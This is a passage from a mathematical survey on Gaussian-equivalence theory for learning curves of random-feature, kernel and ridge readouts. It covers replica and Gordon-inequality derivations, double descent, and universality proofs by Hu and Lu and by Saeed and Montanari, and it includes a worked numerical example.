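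$$\hat V=\frac1V\,\mathbb E[1-A'],\qquad \hat m=\frac{1}{\rho V}\,\mathbb E[sA-mA'],\qquad \hat q=\frac{1}{V^2}\,\mathbb E[(A-a)^2].$$

Here $A'$ is the derivative of $A$ with respect to $a$. Roughly, $\hat m$ is the strength with which the training labels push the weights toward the teacher, $\hat q$ is the strength of the random push that comes along with it, and $\hat V$ is the resistance that the loss puts up against large changes. The conjugates give new values of the original three:

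$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{\omega_i}{\lambda+\hat V\omega_i},\qquad m=\hat m\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{\lambda+\hat V\omega_i},$$

$$q=\hat m^2\sum_i\frac{b_i^2\,\omega_i}{(\lambda+\hat V\omega_i)^2}+\frac{\hat q}{n}\sum_i\frac{\omega_i^2}{(\lambda+\hat V\omega_i)^2}.$$

Repeating both rounds until the numbers stop changing gives the solution, which Loureiro and colleagues proved is unique. The averages are over two or three variables however large $p$ is, so they take little time to compute.

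The last step reads off the errors. For regression with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$,

$$E_{\rm test}=\rho+\sigma^2+q-2m,\qquad E_{\rm train}=\frac{E_{\rm test}}{(1+V)^2}.$$

The first formula is the average of $(y-a)^2$ written out, and the second follows from the shrinking gap between label and score. If the labels are the sign of $s$ and the student predicts the sign of its score, the probability of an error is

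$$E_{\rm class}=\frac1\pi\arccos\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\rho q}}\right).$$

For other losses, the training error is the average of $\ell(y,A)$.

### Factors that differ between versions

Copying the published equations directly into code is risky because their conventions differ from those used here. Loureiro and colleagues sum the losses, whereas the equations above average them, and they divide the score by $\sqrt p$. Their penalty therefore equals $n/p$ times the $\lambda$ used here.

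Their equations are also inconsistent. The main text defines $\rho$ by dividing by the number of student features, but the appendix correctly divides by the number of teacher features. The main text also divides the projected teacher by $\sqrt\rho$, while the ridge equations in the appendix do not. Finally, the error formula omits the factor $\frac12$ in the square loss. The first two errors have no effect when $k=p$ and $\rho=1$, so a test on that case would not catch them. The ridge equations in the appendix are consistent, and the equations above reduce to them.

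### One equation for ridge regression

With the square loss, the conjugates are $\hat V=\hat m=1/(1+V)$ and $\hat q=E_{\rm test}/(1+V)^2$. Define the effective penalty $\Lambda=\lambda(1+V)$. The equation for $V$ then turns into

$$\Lambda=\lambda+\frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_i\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_i+\Lambda},$$

which has one unknown and involves neither the teacher nor the labels. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the test error follows directly. Let $\beta=\Omega^{-1}b$ be the weights that unlimited data would give, with components $\beta_i=b_i/\omega_i$, and let $\sigma_0^2=\sigma^2+\rho-b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$ be the error that would remain. Then

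$$E_{\rm test}=\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sum_i\omega_i\beta_i^2\left(\frac{\Lambda}{\omega_i+\Lambda}\right)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_i+\Lambda}\right)^2}.$$

The ratio $\omega_i/(\omega_i+\Lambda)$ is the fraction of $\beta_i$ that the readout learns on average. The readout learns almost all of the signal in directions with eigenvalues well above $\Lambda$ and almost none in directions with eigenvalues well below it. The numerator adds the unlearned part of the signal to the unavoidable error. The denominator is less than 1, so dividing by it increases the error to account for the noise that the readout fits.

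Random matrix theory leads to the same equation. The fitted weights contain the random matrix $(\hat\Omega+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\hat\Omega$ is the covariance estimated from the $n$ training samples. This matrix does not converge as a whole in the proportional regime. But Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, review a theorem that lets us replace it with the fixed matrix $\big(\Omega/(1+V)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$, with the same $V$ as above, in expressions of the form $\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(A(\hat\Omega+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$ and $c_1^\top(\hat\Omega+\lambda I)^{-1}c_2$, where the matrix $A$ and the vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are given. The test error contains the random matrix twice, so substituting the fixed one gives the wrong answer. The denominator in the formula for $E_{\rm test}$ corrects for this. Oliveira and Paquette use an equation of the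 same kind in their work on weak-to-strong generalisation and trace it to Silverstein and Bai's 1995 theory of sample covariance matrices.

### A curve worked out by hand

Let the student features be independent with variance 1, so that every $\omega_i$ is 1. The teacher is linear in the same features, the signal has variance $\rho=1$, the label noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$, and the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The equation for the effective penalty is now

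$$\Lambda=\lambda+\frac pn\,\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}.$$

For $n<p$ the solution tends to $\Lambda=p/n-1$. For $n>p$ it tends to zero, with $\Lambda/\lambda=1+V$ tending to $1/(1-p/n)$. Inserting these in the error formula gives

$$E_{\rm test}=\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\frac{0.25}{1-n/p}\ \ (n<p),\qquad E_{\rm test}=\frac{0.25}{1-p/n}\ \ (n>p).$$

At $n=p/2$, for example, $\Lambda=1$ and the readout learns half of every coefficient. The numerator is $0.25+0.5^2=0.5$ and the denominator is $1-2\times0.5^2=0.5$, so the test error is 1.0. At $n=2p$, the test error is 0.5 and $V=1$, so the training error is a quarter of the test error, or 0.125.

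| $n/p$ | $V$ | $m$ | $q$ | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | ∞ | 0.9 | 3.15 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The curve starts at 1.25 with no data, falls to 1.0 at $n=p/2$, and then rises without limit as $n$ approaches $p$. It returns to 1.0 only at $n=4p/3$, so a student with $n=p$ samples would do much better trained on only half of them. These values agree with the formula that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved for independent features in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, after adding 0.25. The correction is needed because their formula gives the error against the noise-free target.

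The example also covers some nonlinear networks. Hastie and colleagues proved that certain random features with no linear part, such as a shifted and scaled absolute value, give the same limiting error as independent Gaussian features when the teacher is linear in the features. This limit does not depend on the input dimension.

### Why the error peaks

The table shows that the peak comes from $q$. The covariance $m$ between signal and score improves steadily with more data, but just below $n=p$ the score's variance is several times the signal's. At $n=0.9p$, only 0.81 of the total variance of 3.15 reflects the signal. The remaining 2.34 is error the readout picked up from the training set.

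The divergence comes from the estimated covariance $\hat\Omega$, whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is near $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$. This is 0.086 at $n=2p$, 0.002 at $n=1.1p$ and zero at $n=p$. A small eigenvalue belongs to a combination of features that hardly varies in the training set but varies as much as any other on fresh inputs. The readout needs a very large weight on that combination to fit the label noise, and this weight greatly increases the test error. Both *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) give this explanation.

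On the other side of the peak, where $n<p$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. A vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. As $p$ grows, the student can fit the same labels with smaller weights, so the variance falls again.

A penalty removes the divergence at $n=p$, where the formula gives a test error of 1.43 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.64 for $\lambda=0.25$, the best penalty at that ratio. Hastie and colleagues showed that for independent features, the best penalty is never zero and improves on the unpenalised fit at every ratio of $p$ to $n$.

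Classification error cannot diverge. If the student in the example only has to predict the sign of the signal, the arccosine formula gives an error rate of 30% at $n=0.5p$, 33% at $0.9p$, 50% at $p$ and 15% at $2p$. The error peaks at $n=p$ because the growing variance of the score drives its correlation with the signal to zero.

The ridge formula also predicts where the test error will peak when the eigenvalues differ. With a vanishing penalty and $n<p$, the learned fractions $\omega_i/(\omega_i+\Lambda)$ add up to $n$. If they are all close to 0 or 1, their squares also add up to nearly $n$, and the denominator of the test error is close to zero. Suppose half of the features have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, and the other half have variance 0.0001. With the same signal and noise as before, the test error is 1.0 at $n=p/4$, 12.8 at $n=p/2$ and 1.5 at $n=3p/4$, and it diverges at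 $n=p$. The first peak occurs when the number of samples equals the number of features with variance 1. According to *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, earlier work derived one such peak for each well-separated group of eigenvalues.

### Labels from a real dataset

A real dataset comes with labels but no teacher. For the square loss, this turns out not to matter. Suppose that some teacher, with any feature map, has a signal equal to the label on every one of the $N$ samples in the dataset. Many such teachers exist, with different $\Psi$, $\Phi$ and $\theta_0$. But the equations contain the teacher only through $\rho$ and $b$, and since $s=y$, both follow from the labels:

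$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i^2,\qquad b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\varphi(x_i).$$

Loureiro and colleagues call this the universality of linear teachers. The ridge calculation needs only these numbers and the student covariance $\Omega$, estimated from the same $N$ samples. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, $\rho$ is 1.

Expanding the square makes the result less surprising. For any weights $w$, the average of $(y-w\cdot\varphi(x))^2$ over the dataset is exactly $\rho-2\,w\cdot b+w^\top\Omega w$, with no Gaussian assumption. The Gaussian model is needed only to predict which weights the student will learn from $n$ samples.

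The recipe treats the whole dataset as the population, so $n$ has to stay well below $N$. If the student has at least $N$ linearly independent features, as often happens with kernels, some readout fits all $N$ labels exactly. Then $b^\top\Omega^{-1}b$ equals $\rho$ (with a pseudo-inverse if $\Omega$ is singular), and the predicted error falls to zero as $n$ approaches $N$, but the error on new images does not. Loureiro and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits.

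### Why the recipe does not extend to classification

In classification the labels give only the sign of the signal, so teachers that agree on every label can have different values of $\rho$ and $b$. For example, suppose the student has one standard Gaussian feature $g$ and the label is the sign of $g$. One possible teacher uses $g$ as its signal, which gives $\rho=1$ and $b=1$. Another uses the label itself, which gives $\rho=1$ and $b=\mathbb E|g|\approx0.80$. Any student with a positive weight is always right, but the Gaussian model predicts an error rate of 0% with the first teacher and $\arccos(0.80)/\pi\approx21\%$ with the second. The signal is not observable, so a user could not tell from the data alone which prediction to trust.

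Changing the loss does not solve the problem. Loureiro and colleagues found a mismatch on real images even when they trained with the square loss and took the sign of the score only at the end. The weights were the same as in ridge regression, where the theory worked, but second moments do not determine the rate of wrong signs, as in the earlier sign-flip example. Loureiro and colleagues left open whether some sign teacher would reproduce the classification curves of real data.

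### Two derivations and what they guarantee

The replica method starts from a probability distribution over readout weights, proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, where $L$ is the training objective. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the trained weights $\hat w$. The training and test errors follow from the average of $\log Z$ over random training sets, where $Z$ is the normalising constant. Averaging $\log Z$ directly is hard, so the method uses the identity $\log Z=\lim_{r\to0}(Z^r-1)/r$.

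For a whole number $r$, $Z^r$ describes $r$ copies of the student trained on the same data. After averaging over Gaussian data, the result depends only on the covariances of the copies' scores with the signal and with one another. If the copies are statistically alike, these covariances reduce to $m$, $q$ and the variance of a single copy's score, and letting $r$ go to zero gives the equations above. The derivation doesn't justify extending the formula from whole numbers to $r=0$, and it assumes that the copies are alike. Loureiro and colleagues call the method heuristic, though "seemingly never failing".

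Their proof uses a comparison inequality that Gordon published in 1985, in a sharpened form due to Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi. It begins by rewriting the training problem as a minimum over the weights $w$ and a maximum over a second vector $v$ with one entry per sample. The random data enter only through a term $v^\top Gw$, where $G$ is a Gaussian matrix. The inequality compares this problem with an easier one in which two Gaussian vectors, $g$ and $h$, replace the matrix:

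$$v^\top Gw\quad\longrightarrow\quad \|w\|\,g\cdot v+\|v\|\,h\cdot w .$$

If the loss and penalty are convex and the optimal value of the easier problem is almost certainly close to some number, the optimal value of the original problem is close to the same number. The easier problem reduces to an optimisation over six scalars. Strong convexity then shows that the trained weights, as well as the optimal value, behave alike in both problems.

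The theorem applies to Gaussian features in the proportional regime, under further conditions on the loss and penalty. The probability that the errors differ from their predicted values by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $(C/\varepsilon^2)\,e^{-cn\varepsilon^4}$. The constants $C$ and $c$ are unspecified, so the theorem does not give the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. For a ridge penalty and random Gaussian teacher weights, Loureiro and colleagues also checked that the six scalars satisfy the same equations as the replica quantities.

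Neither derivation covers features that are not Gaussian. For the square loss, Hastie and colleagues used random matrix theory to prove the ridge formulas for features of the form $\Omega^{1/2}g$, where the entries of $g$ are independent but need not be Gaussian, provided that $p/n$ stays away from 1 when there is no penalty. Liao and Mahoney point out that only the mean and variance of the entries of $g$ matter in the limit. The activations of a random hidden layer do not have this form.

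## Why matching two moments can be enough

The learning-curve formulas assume Gaussian student features, yet they closely match simulations with ReLU and tanh features. With the square loss, this is because the trained weights depend on the data only through averages of products, and these averages behave alike for many distributions. With other losses, the score and the teacher's signal must also be nearly jointly Gaussian.

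### The square loss and quadratic forms

Write $\varphi_i$ for the student features of training sample $i$, with mean zero. Minimising the square loss with a ridge penalty gives

$$\hat w=(\hat\Omega+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i y_i\varphi_i,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top .$$

Two feature distributions with the same covariances can therefore give different test errors only if these sample averages scatter differently around their expected values. The scatter does not vanish in the proportional regime, so it has to be the same for both distributions. The quantity $V$, which measures how far one training sample pulls its own score, shows why it often is. For the square loss it has an explicit formula:

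$$V_i=\frac1n\,\varphi_i^\top Q_i\,\varphi_i,\qquad Q_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{l\neq i}\varphi_l\varphi_l^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $Q_i$ does not involve sample $i$, so $V_i$ is a quadratic form $\varphi^\top M\varphi$ with $M$ independent of $\varphi$. Its average over $\varphi_i$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega Q_i)/n$, which depends on the distribution of $\varphi_i$ only through the covariance. A quadratic form concentrates if it is almost always close to its average. For example, the mean square of $p$ independent standard Gaussian numbers is a quadratic form with average 1 and a typical deviation of $\sqrt{2/p}$, which is 4.5% at $p=1{,}000$.

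If quadratic forms concentrate, every $V_i$ is close to $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega Q_i)/n$. Leaving out one sample rather than another hardly changes this trace, so all samples share a single value $V$. The matrix $Q_i$ then behaves like $(\Omega/(1+V)+\lambda I)^{-1}$, and inserting this gives

$$V=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\omega_i}{\lambda+\omega_i/(1+V)},$$

which is the ridge equation derived earlier for Gaussian features. The argument uses nothing about the features except $\Omega$ and concentration.

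Concentration also explains why the part of the label that the features cannot reproduce acts like noise, as Mei and Montanari found for random features. This residual is uncorrelated with the features but may still depend on them. It affects the test error through its square times a quadratic form in the same sample's features. Because the quadratic form is nearly constant, the product averages to roughly the residual's variance times that constant, as it would for independent noise.

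A random hidden layer has concentrated quadratic forms. If $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector, the variance of a function $f(x)$ is at most the average squared length of its gradient (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality). Take $f(x)=\varphi(x)^\top Q\,\varphi(x)/n$ with $\varphi(x)=\sigma(Wx)$. A small change in $x$ changes the features by at most $L\|W\|$ times as much, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation and $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The eigenvalues of $Q$ are at most $1/\lambda$. Together these facts give

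$$\mathrm{Var}(V_i)\le\frac{4L^2\|W\|^2}{\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E\|\varphi\|^2}{n^2}.$$

In the proportional regime, $\|W\|$ stays bounded and $\mathbb E\|\varphi\|^2$ grows like $p$, so the variance shrinks like $1/n$. The bound does not require independent neurons, and it covers the ReLU, for which $L=1$. Yaakoubi and colleagues note that inequalities of this kind hold for any bounded-slope transformation of Gaussian vectors, including many generative models of images.

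Matching covariances is not enough without concentration, even for the square loss. Suppose each sample has a single nonzero feature, at a random position, with value $\sqrt p$ or $-\sqrt p$. The covariance matrix is the identity, as for independent standard Gaussian features. With $n=2p$ samples, a noiseless linear teacher and a vanishing penalty, the Gaussian student recovers the teacher exactly. But a fraction $e^{-2}\approx13.5\%$ of the features are zero in every training sample, so the true student cannot learn their weights. If the teacher's weights are spread evenly, the true student's test error is about 13.5% of the signal variance.

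### Ridge formulas at finite size

The theory so far describes a limit, but *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proves that the ridge formula for the test error is also accurate at finite $n$, including for feature vectors with infinitely many entries, which most kernels have. If quadratic forms concentrate and the penalty is fixed and positive, the relative difference between the actual and predicted test error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for every target with finite variance. Because the difference is relative, the prediction stays useful even when the test error goes to zero.

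Nonlinear kernels need a weaker condition, because some of their features are high-degree polynomials, whose quadratic forms fluctuate a lot. Misiakiewicz and Saeed order the features by eigenvalue and split them into two groups. The leading features need to concentrate only loosely. The rest must contribute nearly a multiple of the identity to the matrix of inner products between samples, so that they act as an extra ridge penalty, like the feature noise $\kappa_\star^2$ of a wide random layer. Both conditions hold for kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs on a sphere, and the relative error is then at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. The result covers sample sizes far beyond the proportional regime. In simulations at $d=24$ with up to 20,000 samples, the formula reproduced learning curves with several peaks.

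The formula also lets a user estimate the test error from the training data alone, because the training error equals $E_{\rm test}/(1+V)^2$ and $V$ can be computed from the inner products between training samples. Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalised cross-validation, since the 1970s. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that it is accurate for all penalties at once, down to zero, under the same conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions are hard to verify for real data, and that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error stays random at every sample size.

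In these formulas the hidden layer is given, and the user has to know its covariance matrix. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, removed this step by treating the hidden weights as a second random sample. They expand a neuron's activation as

$$\sigma(w_j\cdot x)=\sum_k\sqrt{\omega_k}\;e_k(x)\,h_k(w_j),$$

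where the functions $e_k$ have variance 1 over random inputs and are uncorrelated with one another, and the functions $h_k$ are the same over random weights. The numbers $\omega_k$ now belong to the activation and the two distributions, not to one particular draw of $W$. With the score scaled as $w\cdot\varphi(x)/\sqrt p$, the equations of Defilippis and colleagues reduce to a single equation for an effective penalty $\Lambda$:

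$$\lambda=\Lambda\Big(1-\frac Tn\Big)\Big(1-\frac Tp\Big),\qquad T=\sum_k\frac{\omega_k}{\omega_k+\Lambda}.$$

Here $T$ is roughly the number of functions $e_k$ that the student learns, and it cannot exceed $n$ or $p$. Samples and neurons enter the equation symmetrically because the same concentration argument applies to each. As $p$ goes to infinity, the equation becomes the ridge equation $\Lambda=\lambda+\Lambda T/n$. At $n=p$ it gives $1-T/n=\sqrt{\lambda/\Lambda}$. This quantity goes to zero as the penalty $\lambda$ does, which produces the double descent peak.

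The test error follows from $\Lambda$ as before. Let $\beta_k$ be the coefficient of $e_k$ in the target, let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the label noise, and define

$$D=\sum_k\frac{\omega_k^2}{(\omega_k+\Lambda)^2},\qquad \chi=\frac{1}{p-D}\sum_k\frac{\omega_k}{(\omega_k+\Lambda)^2},\qquad \Upsilon=\frac pn\Big[\frac{T^2}{p^2}+\Big(1-\frac Tp\Big)^2\frac{D}{p-D}\Big].$$

Then

$$E_{\rm test}=\frac{1}{1-\Upsilon}\Big[\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\Lambda^2\sum_k\frac{(1+\chi\,\omega_k)\,\beta_k^2}{(\omega_k+\Lambda)^2}\Big].$$

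With unlimited data, $T=p$ and the error without label noise simplifies to $\sum_k\beta_k^2\,\Lambda/(\omega_k+\Lambda)$. For ReLU neurons, each of the $d$ input coordinates has $\omega_k=\kappa_1^2/d=0.25/d$. The $\omega_k$ of the nonlinear functions sum to $\kappa_\star^2\approx0.091$, and each is so small that together they add $\kappa_\star^2/\Lambda$ to $T$. Solving $T=p$ at $p=d$ gives $\Lambda\approx0.20/d$, so about 45% of the variance of a linear target remains unexplained, the same as in the noisy linear model.

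Since the formula holds for any $n$ and $p$, we can also use it to find how many neurons are enough. For example, if $\omega_k=k^{-2}$ and $\beta_k^2=k^{-3}$, the best possible error above the label noise falls like $n^{-2/3}$. Defilippis and colleagues find that about $n^{1/3}$ neurons suffice to reach this rate, while an earlier guarantee by Rudi and Rosasco required about $n^{2/3}$. For a million samples, this reduces the number of neurons from 10,000 to 100, apart from constant factors.

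The proof assumes that quadratic forms concentrate both for the functions $e_k$ of the input and for the functions $h_k$ of the weights. Defilippis and colleagues call this restrictive and say that many nonlinear layers violate it. They expect a weaker condition, like the split used for kernels, to be enough. Their formula agreed closely with simulations that the theorem doesn't cover, such as one that used 300 images of clothing and random error-function features.

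### Other losses and the central limit theorem

Under the logistic loss, $\hat w$ has no explicit formula, but $V$ is still a quadratic form and still concentrates. A sample's score after training, $A$, is now a nonlinear function of its label and its score before training, $a$, so the averages that determine the learning curve depend on the whole joint distribution of $a$ and the signal $s$. If $a$ and $s$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the variances $\rho$ and $q$ and the covariance $m$ determine that distribution, and the equations of the Gaussian model apply.

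For a random hidden layer and a linear signal, the Hermite expansion suggests why the pair should be Gaussian. For any readout weights $w$,

$$w\cdot\varphi(x)=\kappa_0\,w\cdot\mathbf 1+\kappa_1\,(W^\top w)\cdot x+w\cdot r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ collects the higher-degree terms. The middle term is exactly Gaussian, jointly with the signal $\theta_0\cdot x$. The last term is a weighted sum of $p$ variables that are almost uncorrelated, so a central limit theorem should make it Gaussian too, provided that no few weights dominate.

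Goldt and colleagues proved such a theorem for weights chosen in advance. The inputs are Gaussian, the first-layer weight vectors have length 1, and no readout weight exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt p$. The activation is smooth, or merely has bounded slope at the price of a slower rate. The theorem bounds the distance between the joint distribution of score and signal and the Gaussian distribution with the same first two moments. One term of the bound is

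$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq j}\rho_{ij}^4\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the weight vectors of neurons $i$ and $j$. For random weights the sum stays bounded in the proportional regime, so this term vanishes. A group of $c$ nearly identical neurons adds about $c^2$ to the sum, so the term stays small if $c$ is well below $p^{1/4}$, which is 10 for $p=10{,}000$.

Another term in the bound stays small only if the teacher's direction does not line up too strongly with the first-layer weights. The remaining two grow if the readout uses certain combinations of neurons, which depend on the overlaps and on the Hermite coefficients $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. For random first-layer weights and an odd activation, the whole bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt p$. For the ReLU, which has $c_2\neq0$, Goldt and colleagues obtain this rate only when the readout weights nearly sum to zero.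 If the first-layer weight vectors are orthogonal, the neurons are independent, and the theorem reduces to a version of the classical central limit theorem.

Because trained weights are not fixed in advance, training can select exactly those directions in which the features are not Gaussian. *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) gives an example with $p$ independent features that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The weight vector must have length 1, and the loss is zero when the score is $+1$ or $-1$ and positive otherwise. A readout that puts all its weight on one feature has zero loss on every sample, but the Gaussian surrogate's training loss stays above a positive constant once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $p$. Ridge regression on the same features would still follow the Gaussian formulas, because their quadratic forms concentrate.

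A proof for trained weights therefore has to show that the weights stay away from such directions, and that the true and surrogate students have the same $q$ and $m$ even though their weights differ.

### Hu and Lu's proof

Hu and Lu compare the random layer with the noisy linear model by replacing the features of one sample at a time, a technique that goes back to Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem. They construct the surrogate features from the same inputs, so the labels do not change. Training problem $k$ uses surrogate features for the first $k$ samples and true features for the rest, so problem 0 is the original and problem $n$ is fully Gaussian.

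Let $L_k$ be the smallest value of the total loss plus penalty in problem $k$, so that $L_k/n$ is the penalised training error. There are $n$ swaps, so each may change the expected value of $L_k$ only by an amount that goes to zero. Any single sample adds an amount of order 1 to $L_k$, so it is not enough that one sample has little influence. The average increase in $L_k$ from adding a sample must be the same for true features and surrogate features, up to an error that goes to zero.

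To compare these costs, Hu and Lu leave sample $k$ out. Problems $k-1$ and $k$ both consist of the same $n-1$ samples plus one more. Near the weights fitted to the $n-1$ samples, the objective is almost quadratic, and adding the last sample costs approximately

$$\min_t\ \ell(y_k,t)+\frac{(t-a)^2}{2V},$$

where $a$ is the score of the new sample under the leave-one-out weights. The minimising $t$ is $A$, the sample's score after training. The approximation is off by at most about $1/\sqrt p$, up to logarithmic factors.

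The loss depends on the new features only through $V$ and $a$. $V$ concentrates on nearly the same value for true and surrogate features. The leave-one-out weights are independent of sample $k$, so they can be treated as fixed when averaging over that sample, and a central limit theorem applies to $a$ and the signal together. Hu and Lu proved a version of this theorem whose error is proportional to the largest readout weight. Unlike the theorem of Goldt and colleagues, it requires every pair of neurons to have a small overlap.

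Leaving the sample out is essential because training the readout pulls the scores of its training samples toward their labels, so those scores are not Gaussian. Hu and Lu plotted such scores for a logistic classifier with tanh features at $d=600$, $p=900$ and $n=1{,}800$. The histograms visibly differed from a bell curve, and the difference grew as the penalty shrank.

It remains to show that no weight dominates, which Hu and Lu call a nontrivial challenge. They prove that, when weights are scaled so that a typical one has size 1, the expected square of the largest weight is at most a power of $\log p$. This holds in all $n+1$ intermediate problems, except for a very unlikely set of first-layer weights. Each swap then changes the expected total by at most about $1/\sqrt p$, up to logarithmic factors. Adding the changes from all $n$ swaps and dividing by $n$ gives the same bound on the difference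 between the expected training errors.

To show that the test errors also match, we add a small multiple $\tau$ of the score variance $w^\top\Omega w$ to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to $\tau$, at $\tau=0$, is the score variance $q$ of the trained weights. The swapping argument also works for the modified objective, so the two models have the same minimum for every small $\tau$. They therefore have the same $q$, provided the minimum in the Gaussian model converges to a function that is differentiable at $\tau=0$. Adding a multiple of the covariance between score and signal shows in the same way that they have the same $m$. By the central limit theorem applied to a fresh input, equal $q$ and $m$ imply equal test errors.

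The theorem holds in the proportional regime under these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on one projection of the input | The linear part of the score is exactly Gaussian, jointly with the signal |
| Independent Gaussian first-layer weights, drawn without looking at the data | Overlaps between neurons are small, and the largest singular value of $W$ is bounded |
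| Odd activation with three bounded derivatives | The average activation and the quadratic Hermite term vanish |
| Convex loss with three derivatives, such as the square or logistic loss | The objective is nearly quadratic around the leave-one-out weights |
| Smooth, strongly convex penalty, such as ridge | One more sample moves the trained weights only slightly |

The hinge loss is not differentiable at the margin, so the theorem does not cover it.

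### A condition on the weights the fit can reach

Saeed and Montanari replaced the random layer by a general condition on the features. A set $S$ of weight vectors is a domain of Gaussianity if it is convex, contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$, and satisfies

$$\sup_{w\in S}\Big|\mathbb E\big[f(w\cdot\varphi)\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(w\cdot z)\big]\Big|\to0$$

for every bounded function $f$ with bounded slope, where $z$ is the Gaussian surrogate. In other words, the score of every readout in $S$ is nearly Gaussian on a fresh input. Saeed and Montanari proved that if the student may choose only weights in $S$, and the teacher's weights also lie in $S$, then the smallest training loss has the same limit for the true features and the surrogate. If the label depends on the input directly, the input is appended to the feature vector and the student's weights on it are fixed at zero.

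The score and the signal are jointly Gaussian because of the shape of $S$. Since $S$ is convex and symmetric, it contains half the difference between the teacher's and the student's weights as well as the weights themselves. In the sign-flip example, the signal is the feature $g$ with its sign reversed one time in four. Half the difference between signal and feature is therefore zero three times in four, so it is not Gaussian, and no domain of Gaussianity contains both directions.

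The theorem does not need a convex loss, and the readout can have several outputs that feed another nonlinear layer. Hu and Lu control how far the trained weights move at each swap, which is impossible in general when the objective has many minima. Saeed and Montanari instead blend the two datasets continuously, using features $\sin(t)\,\varphi_i+\cos(t)\,z_i$, and bound the change in the minimum objective value without tracking the weights that attain it.

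Their results on the test error need more assumptions. One sufficient condition is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, provided that the errors of the Gaussian model converge. If the student can fit its training data perfectly, many weight vectors do so. Under mild conditions on the Gaussian model, the theorem then shows only that the smallest test error among these vectors matches that of the Gaussian model. An algorithm may find a solution with a different test error.

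### Does the condition assume the conclusion?

Yaakoubi and colleagues object that these assumptions "effectively enforce a central limit theorem" for the trained score, because if every weight vector the student may choose gives a Gaussian score, then so does the trained one. They also point out that trained weights can align with structure in the data and leave the set of allowed vectors, as happens with some clustered data. The condition is stronger than necessary, because with the square loss the errors can match even when the score is not Gaussian.

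Saeed and Montanari argue that the theorem is still far from trivial. Their condition concerns each weight vector separately, on a fresh input. The training loss, however, is an average over samples that the weights have adapted to, and on those samples the scores are generally not Gaussian, even when the features are. The condition does not involve the labels, the loss or the training procedure, so one can check it from the feature map alone.

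They did this for two kinds of features. For random features with a smooth, mean-zero activation, $S$ can be the set of weight vectors of bounded length whose largest entry is at most a constant times $p^{-\alpha}$, for any fixed $\alpha>0$. A typical entry has size $p^{-1/2}$, so the condition excludes only vectors with an entry far larger than that.

The other kind is neural tangent features, which describe how the output of a two-layer network responds to small changes in its first-layer weights. With $M$ hidden neurons there are $p=Md$ of them, the products $\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x_i$. Here $S$ consists of the readouts whose weights, arranged in a $d\times M$ matrix, have largest singular value at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$. This excludes, for example, a readout that gives equal weight to all $d$ features of one neuron and none to the rest. Its score is a Gaussian variable multiplied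 by $\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)$, and this product is not Gaussian. The result assumes that $M$ grows in proportion to $d$, so that $n$ grows like $d^2$, and that $\sigma'$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with its argument.

These checks establish that every readout in $S$ has a nearly Gaussian score. They do not establish that an unrestricted fit ends up in $S$, so the objection is valid on that point. For random features with a convex loss and a ridge penalty, Hu and Lu's bound on the largest weight provides the missing step. For independent features, Saeed and Montanari give three sufficient conditions, two on the Gaussian model alone and one on a mixed model in which a vanishing fraction of the features keep their true distribution. They verify these conditions for regression with a convex loss and a ridge penalty.

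For random features with more than $(1+\delta)n$ neurons and no penalty, there is a proof that if some best fit has bounded length, then another equally good fit has no large entries. This implies that, in the limit, zero training loss is attainable for the true features exactly when it is attainable for the surrogate. For neural tangent features, the evidence is numerical. With $n=200$ and a non-convex loss, the training and test errors agreed closely with those of the surrogate, and the trained weights stayed within the required bounds even when the fit did not enforce them.

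## Experiments on real data and trained networks

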